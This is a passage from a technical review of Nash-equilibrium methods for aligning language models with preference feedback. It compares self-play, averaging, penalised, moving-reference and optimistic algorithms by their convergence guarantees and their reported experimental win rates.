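Munos and colleagues acknowledge that the averaged network need not equal the mixture of past policies, and call it a reasonable first-order approximation. They tested the algorithm on summarising posts from the TL;DR dataset. All their models started from the same fine-tuned language model and trained for 10,000 steps, and the game methods penalised moving away from that starting model. A larger model, PaLM 2, then judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of models, so the margin of error is at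 most 2.3 percentage points.

For each value of β, the researchers evaluated the last policy and the averaged network. The table gives the win rate of each in per cent.

| Opponent | β = 0.999, last | β = 0.999, averaged | β = 0.9995, last | β = 0.9995, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 97.0 | 97.7 | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| RLHF | 46.8 | 47.7 | 32.0 | 51.0 |
| Self-play | 44.5 | 46.4 | 36.2 | 48.8 |
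| Nash-MD | 39.1 | 40.0 | 27.0 | 44.7 |
| Best response to starting model | 74.3 | 75.2 | 64.0 | 77.4 |

Nash-MD trains against a geometric mean of the current policy and the starting model. Its strongest version, the one in the table, beat every other model in the experiment, including all four from Nash-EMA.

Munos and colleagues write that the Nash-EMA models also lose to RLHF, and suggest that the first-order approximation may suit this task poorly. But the averaged network with β = 0.9995 scored 51.0 per cent against RLHF, which is a statistical tie. In a second comparison, which used the training preference model and included the penalty for distance from the starting model, all four Nash-EMA models beat RLHF, with scores between 53 and 67 per cent. Because these scores include the penalty, they do not show that the Nash-EMA models wrote better summaries.

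Averaging clearly helped when the memory was longer (β = 0.9995), with the averaged network beating the last policy from the same run in 65.9 per cent of comparisons. With β = 0.999, the two were about equal. The last policy may have suffered from training against an older opponent. Training only against the starting model, the extreme case, produced one of the weakest policies in the experiment.

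The win rate of the strongest rival in the experiment also gives a lower bound on each model's exploitability. Nash-MD beat the averaged network with β = 0.9995 in 55.3 per cent of comparisons, the self-play model in 59.2 per cent and the RLHF model in 59.8 per cent. By this measure, the averaged network was somewhat harder to exploit than the last policy of ordinary self-play. Testing each model against a rival trained specifically to beat it could change that order.

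None of these comparisons directly tests the approximation, because none of the 14 models was an actual mixture of past policies. A direct test would save checkpoints during a Nash-EMA run and sample them with the same weights as the moving average. If opponents did equally well against this mixture and the averaged network, the approximation would be good, and the algorithm's weak results would need another explanation. Tuning could be one, since Munos and colleagues used the same settings for all their game methods rather than optimising each separately.

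### A moving average as an anchor

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use a moving average in a less demanding role. Their algorithm, Nash Prox, trains the policy against itself with two penalties, one for distance from a fixed reference model and one for distance from an anchor that slowly follows the policy. After each training step, the anchor's weights move a fraction κ of the way towards the policy's:

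θ_anchor ← (1 − κ)θ_anchor + κθ

At the end, the developer deploys the trained policy and discards the anchor.

The convergence proof covers a version that keeps the anchor fixed for a set number of steps and then replaces it with a copy of the current policy, so it involves no averaging of weights. Tiapkin and colleagues introduce the moving average as a practical substitute, with 1/κ steps corresponding roughly to one period between replacements, but do not extend the proof to it. In simulated games with 100 possible responses, the moving average led to lower exploitability than copying the policy every 10, 100 or 1,000 steps.

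They also shrink κ during training, with κₜ = 1/(ct + 1). With c = 1, the anchor would be the simple average of all past weights. Their simulated games use c = 0.3, so about half of the anchor comes from the last fifth of the run. The anchor therefore averages over a longer period as the run continues, and that period can eventually exceed the length of a fixed-length cycle.

On a language model with 4 billion parameters, Nash Prox beat Online IPO, a self-play method without the moving anchor, in 56.3 per cent of comparisons. Tiapkin and colleagues attribute this advantage to the additional penalty, but the two runs also differed in learning rate and in the strength of the penalty towards the reference model, because the researchers chose the best settings for each method. The win rates exclude about 40 per cent of pairs, for which the judge gave inconsistent answers when the order of the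 responses changed.

Errors from averaging weights matter less for an anchor than for a deployed policy. The anchor only has to discourage abrupt changes, so it does not have to match the average policy's win rates. If the policy's weights converge, their moving average converges to the same weights, and the difference between averaging weights and averaging probabilities disappears.

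## Methods that make the final policy converge

The self-play update can be changed so that the policies stop cycling and the last checkpoint approaches an equilibrium without averaging. The published methods penalize the policy for drifting from a reference model, move that reference during training, or compute each step against a predicted opponent.

### A penalty that pulls the policy inwards

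With a penalty of strength τ for distance from a fixed reference policy ρ, usually the starting model, the payoff becomes

J_τ(π, π′) = J(π, π′) − τ KL(π‖ρ) + τ KL(π′‖ρ)

Each player pays for its own distance, so the game stays symmetric and zero-sum. INPO applies multiplicative weights to this game:

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) × ρ(y)^(ητ) × exp(η mₜ(y))

In every round, the first two factors pull the policy a fraction ητ of the way back towards ρ, measured in log-probabilities. Write π_τ for the equilibrium of the penalised game. For very small steps, the calculation that earlier gave a constant divergence now gives

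d/dt KL(π_τ‖π) = −τ [KL(π_τ‖π) + KL(π‖π_τ)]

The margins cancel again, leaving only the effect of the penalty. The orbit becomes an inward spiral, and the divergence shrinks at least as fast as e^(−τt).

Finite steps push the policy outwards by an amount proportional to η², while the inward pull is proportional to ητ, so the step size η has to be small compared with the penalty τ. Liu and colleagues prove that when η ≤ τ/(τ² + ½), each round cuts the divergence by at least a fraction ητ/2. The original analysis of INPO gives a slower rate of 1/T and assumes that the policy always stays close to the reference. Zhou and colleagues point out that nobody has verified this assumption and that doing so is not straightforward.

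The limit π_τ is an equilibrium of the penalised game, not of the original one. In the three-response game, with (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) as the reference and τ = 0.1, the policy converges to (0.275, 0.280, 0.445), whose exploitability in the original game is 0.029. Reducing τ to 0.01 moves the limit to (0.356, 0.270, 0.374) and lowers the exploitability to 0.0045. But it also reduces the largest permitted step size, and the theorem's bound on the number of rounds needed to cut the divergence by a factor of e rises from about 100 to about 10,000.

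For any game, no rival gains by deviating from π_τ once it has paid the penalty, so

J(π′, π_τ) ≤ τ KL(π′‖ρ)

A rival policy can therefore gain at most τ for each nat of its divergence from the reference. If the best reply is a single response with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ under the reference, its divergence is 100 nats, so guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.05 requires τ = 0.0005. At that τ, the theorem's bound shrinks by a factor of e about every 4 million rounds. The regret bound for the average policy guarantees the same exploitability after 20,000 rounds in total.

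### How Nash-MD samples its opponent

Nash-MD, the main algorithm of Munos and colleagues, solves the same penalised game with a different opponent. Each round, it forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference, with exponents 1 − ητ and ητ. It then takes a multiplicative weights step from this mixture, using each response's margin against the mixture instead of against the current policy. With a fixed step size, the divergence from π_τ falls geometrically, but only to a floor proportional to η/τ. Smaller steps lower the floor, and with well-chosen step sizes the divergence falls at a rate of 1/T.

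Sampling whole responses from a geometric mixture is difficult because the normaliser is a sum over all responses. Munos and colleagues approximate the mixture one token at a time. At each position, they combine the two models' next-token probabilities using the same exponents as in the full mixture, normalise over the vocabulary and draw a token. In practice, they take a weighted average of the two models' logits.

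The exact mixture and the token-by-token version give different policies. Suppose both models start with A or B with equal probability and always continue A in the same way. After B, the current policy writes D 99 per cent of the time and E otherwise, while the reference does the opposite. In an exact mixture with exponents of one half, the response starting with A has a weight of 0.5 before normalisation, and the two starting with B have weights of about 0.05 each, so the mixture starts with B only 17 per cent of the time. The token-by-token version starts with B half the time, because the two models agree on the first token. The exact mixture makes openings less likely if the models disagree later in the response, but normalising at every token ignores that later disagreement.

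The convergence theorem assumes that the opponent is the exact mixture, so the approximation used in practice adds an error that the theorem does not bound. The approximation is also slow because both models have to run for every token. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD out of their language model experiments because they estimated that one configuration would take on the order of 1,000 GPU-hours. They identified sampling from the mixture as the main bottleneck.

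### Moving the reference

The penalty biases the result only as long as the reference differs from an equilibrium. Magnetic Preference Optimization and COMAL therefore work in stages. They solve the penalised game, make its equilibrium the new reference, and solve again with the same penalty strength. If ρₖ is the reference in stage k, the solution satisfies

ρₖ₊₁(y) = ρₖ(y) × exp(m(y)/τ) / Z

This looks like a multiplicative weights step of size 1/τ, except that m(y) is the margin of y against the new policy ρₖ₊₁ instead of the old one. That difference reverses the drift. Taking logarithms and averaging over ρₖ₊₁, whose margin against itself is zero, gives log Z = −KL(ρₖ₊₁‖ρₖ). For any Nash policy π* of the original game,

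KL(π*‖ρₖ₊₁) − KL(π*‖ρₖ) = −KL(ρₖ₊₁‖ρₖ) − J(π*, ρₖ₊₁)/τ

Both terms on the right are zero or negative. Here log Z is negative in every stage that changes the policy, whereas in ordinary self-play it was positive and pushed the policy outwards.

Starting from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) with τ = 0.1, the divergence falls from 0.122 to 0.021, 0.004 and 0.0008 over three stages, and the exploitability falls from 0.140 to 0.007. But each stage is a complete game, and under the theorem for the penalised game, reducing the inner error a hundredfold takes up to 470 rounds per stage, or about 1,400 for all three. In the 42-round COMAL run on a language model, Liu and colleagues first moved the reference after 12 rounds.

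The abstract of *Magnetic Preference Optimization* mentions convergence to the original equilibrium alongside a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor per round. Wang and colleagues prove that rate only within a stage. For the original game, they prove convergence in the limit, without saying how many stages it takes. COMAL's theorem has no rate for the original game either.

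Wang and colleagues note that it is hard to tell when training has reached a stage's equilibrium, so their implementation moves the reference on a fixed schedule. It also keeps the opponent fixed between these updates, which matters more. Maximising the win rate against the old reference, minus τ times the divergence from it, gives

π(y) ∝ ρₖ(y) × exp(mₖ(y)/τ)

where mₖ(y) is the margin against the old reference. This is an ordinary multiplicative weights step of size 1/τ, which moves the policy outwards in a cyclic game. Stopping early only makes the step smaller. The theorem requires the opponent to change along with the policy during a stage, so it does not cover this implementation.

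Nash Prox also has a moving anchor, but it always keeps its penalty towards the fixed reference, so its target is the penalised equilibrium π_τ. Tiapkin and colleagues contrast it with COMAL on this point. The moving anchor is there for stability. Most proofs in this field treat the policy as a table with a separate adjustable number for every response, whereas Tiapkin and colleagues analyse policies with shared parameters. For plain self-play with a penalty, their proof requires τ to exceed a threshold that depends on how sharply the policy changes with its parameters, and adding the moving anchor removes this requirement.

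Their theorem still requires larger batches of comparisons as training continues. It also requires a parameterisation regular enough that small gradients imply a nearly optimal policy. They verify this regularity for tabular policies and for one more general class, but not for language models.

### Looking ahead

Solving a whole game to find the next opponent takes a lot of computation, but a prediction that takes little computation is enough to reverse the drift. EGPO, the extragradient method of Zhou and colleagues, takes a trial step to a look-ahead policy, then returns to the starting point and takes the real step using the margins against the look-ahead policy. This doubles the number of margin estimates per round but avoids the inner optimisation.

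Near the equilibrium of the three-response game, ordinary multiplicative weights with a step size of 1 doubles the divergence in about 16 rounds. With the look-ahead step and no penalty, the divergence halves in about 16 rounds. At a step size of 0.1, halving takes about 1,600 rounds, because the inward pull and the outward drift it replaces are both proportional to the square of the step size.

Optimistic multiplicative weights saves the second estimate by using the previous round's margins to extrapolate:

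log πₜ₊₁(y) = log πₜ(y) + η(2mₜ(y) − mₜ₋₁(y)) + constant

If a response's margin is falling, the update already accounts for a further fall. Near the equilibrium, small steps produce about the same inward pull as EGPO. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove that the final policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game if at least one Nash policy gives every response positive probability. After initially irregular progress, the divergence shrinks geometrically. They confirmed this in simulated games with 10 responses but lacked the resources to test the method on a language model.

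EGPO provably converges at a geometric rate in the penalised game and at a 1/T rate in the original one. The 1/T rate requires the developer to choose τ in advance from the target accuracy, use a uniform distribution over all N responses as the reference, and keep the step size η below about 1/(2N). The number of rounds is then proportional to 1/(ηε), where ε is the target duality gap, which is twice the target exploitability. With 1,000 responses and a target exploitability of 0.05, η is about 1/2,000 and ε is 0.1, so training takes roughly 2,000/0.1 = 20,000 rounds before logarithmic factors. With 10⁴⁷⁰ responses, the same target takes more than 10⁴⁷¹ rounds.

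The tiny step size may be needed only for this particular proof. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) cites a rate for a closely related penalised extragradient method that depends on the number of responses only through its logarithm. That would reduce the number of rounds to a conceivable range, although the method would still require exact updates.

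Noise is harder to avoid. If the margin estimates have variance σ², Zhou and colleagues guarantee only that the divergence from π_τ falls to 4σ² log(3N)/τ. A weaker penalty reduces the bias but raises this floor. In the three-response game with τ = 0.01, lowering the floor to 0.01 would take about 22,000 comparisons per response in every round.

### Does ONPO's guarantee cover the final policy?

ONPO, from *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), is another optimistic method. Its abstract can be read to mean that the final policy converges at a linear rate, but Zhou and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both list a guarantee for the average policy, which needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε to reach a duality gap of ε.

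The two comparisons share three authors, so the second does not independently confirm the first, but the theory supports both. The regret bound for optimistic updates gives a 1/T rate for the average policy but does not limit the exploitability of any single checkpoint. The word "linear" may have caused some of the confusion. At a 1/T rate, the number of rounds grows linearly with 1/ε, but that rate is far slower than linear convergence. Without a further condition, such as a penalty or a full-support equilibrium, ONPO's guarantee is best read as a 1/T rate for the average.

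### Rates and assumptions

The table leaves out logarithmic factors and assumes exact updates for every method except Nash Prox. "Penalised" and "original" refer to the game whose equilibrium the policy approaches. The rates use different measures of distance, so methods with the same entry may converge at different speeds.

| Method | Guarantee covers | Game | Rate | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
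| SPPO | Average | Original | 1/√T | Small steps |
| ONPO | Average | Original | 1/T | None beyond exact updates |
| Nash-MD | Final policy | Penalised | 1/T | Exact geometric mixture, well-chosen steps |
| INPO | Final policy | Penalised | Geometric | η ≤ τ/(τ² + ½) |
| Nash Prox (anchor replaced in stages) | Final policy | Penalised | 1/T for tables, 1/√T more generally | Regular parameterisation, growing batches |
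| Magnetic Preference Optimization | Final policy | Original | None proved | Long stages, moving opponent |
| COMAL | Final policy | Original | None proved | Exact solution of each stage, full-support Nash policy |
| EGPO | Final policy | Penalised | Geometric | Step size below about 1/(2N) |
| EGPO | Final policy | Original | 1/T | Also a uniform reference and a preset penalty |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Final policy | Original | Geometric after an initial phase | Full-support Nash policy |

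Theorems for the average alone have not disappeared. Huang and colleagues published theirs, for an algorithm called Dynamic SPPO, in 2026.

### Gibberish and paraphrases

It is very doubtful that a full-support Nash policy exists for free text, though Chen and colleagues call its existence a natural assumption. If a Nash policy gives every response positive probability, then every response ties with that policy, by the earlier argument about constant divergence. Even a string of random characters would have to win half its comparisons against the policy. The assumption also fails on the easiest prompts, where one response beats all the others and the only Nash policy always gives that response.

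Liu and colleagues restrict the game to responses that the starting model can produce, but this barely helps because a softmax gives every token a positive probability, so the model can in principle produce any string. Excluding unlikely tokens during sampling would remove most of the gibberish, but the assumption would still fail if even one coherent response lost to the equilibrium.

Chen and colleagues set out to improve an older theorem for optimistic multiplicative weights, which assumes that the Nash policy is unique. Paraphrases make that assumption implausible. If the judge treats two responses alike, a policy can move probability from one to the other without changing any win rate, so a Nash policy that uses either response is not unique.

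These methods may still converge when the assumption fails. For moving references, the identity above only requires the starting model to give positive probability to the responses that the Nash policy uses, and Wang and colleagues' theorem has a similar but weaker requirement. For optimistic updates, Chen and colleagues measure in their proof how long a rare response takes to recover, and this time has no limit if the response's probability can fall to zero.

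Even with full support, their rate is of little use for text. The bound on the length of the initial phase contains the factor N²/q⁶, where q is the smallest probability in the equilibrium that the method approaches. Since q is at most 1/N, this factor is at least N⁸, which is 10³⁷⁶⁰ for the 100-token responses considered earlier.

### Why optimistic updates can be arbitrarily slow

A sharper analysis could improve those constants, but it could not produce one rate that holds for every game. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (2024), which Cai and colleagues cite, proves that for any number of rounds, there is a zero-sum game with two choices per player in which the final policies of optimistic multiplicative weights are still a fixed distance from equilibrium. This is compatible with the geometric rate of Chen and colleagues, which depends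 on the game and can be arbitrarily slow.

A preference game with only two responses cannot be that hard, since one of them beats the other or they tie. But four responses are enough to reproduce the difficulty. Let A be the first player's payoffs in the two-player game, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let each response consist of a row i and a column j. Define the margin of (i, j) against (k, l) as

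½ (A[i, l] − A[k, j])

Swapping the responses flips the sign, so this is a valid preference game. If the policy starts uniform, each update adds a row term and a column term to the log-probability. The row and column parts of the policy therefore stay independent, and each follows the original algorithm with half the step size. The exploitability is half the duality gap of the two-player game, so it can also stay high no matter how many rounds the algorithm runs.

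The policy adapts slowly because a response's log-probability is essentially the sum of all its past margins. If a response has a margin of −0.1 for 1,000 rounds with a step size of 0.5, its log-probability falls by 50 nats. If the margin then rises to +0.01, recovering those 50 nats takes 10,000 rounds. A penalty prevents this by pulling log-probabilities towards the reference, so that margins from much more than 1/(ητ) rounds ago have little effect. The drawback is that the policy converges to the penalised equilibrium instead of the original one.

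### Turning the average into the final policy

Cai and colleagues found a way to get the fast rate of the average for the final policy in the original game. Their reduction, called A2L, runs a standard learner in the background. In round t the player does not use the learner's newest policy πₜ, but the average π̄ₜ of all the policies the learner has produced so far. The player then observes each response's margin against the opponent's average, m̄ₜ(y). Because margins against a mixture are averages, the player can recover the margin against the opponent's newest hidden policy:

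mₜ(y) = t × m̄ₜ(y) − (t − 1) × m̄ₜ₋₁(y)

The learner receives mₜ and updates as if it had played πₜ. The last policy played is then exactly the average of the hidden policies. If the learner uses optimistic multiplicative weights, the last policy's exploitability falls in proportion to 1/T. This bound depends on the number of responses only through its logarithm, holds after every round, and doesn't require a full-support assumption.

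The reduction needs a running average that a network cannot generally form exactly, and Cai and colleagues list computing it among the reduction's limitations. A table can hold that average, but for a language model it is the same mixture of checkpoints as before, which the developer has to store, imitate or approximate. Averaging the network weights would not work, because the recovery formula uses averaged probabilities. The formula also magnifies errors. In round 1,000, an error of 0.01 in one observed margin becomes an error of 10 in the recovered margin, although true margins never exceed one half.

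A developer running self-play does not need the recovery step, because the hidden policy is available to use directly as the opponent. Without that step, A2L is ordinary self-play followed by deployment of the average. The reduction is useful for independent players who see only their own payoffs and whose actual play must converge, but it does not give a language model developer a single network to deploy.
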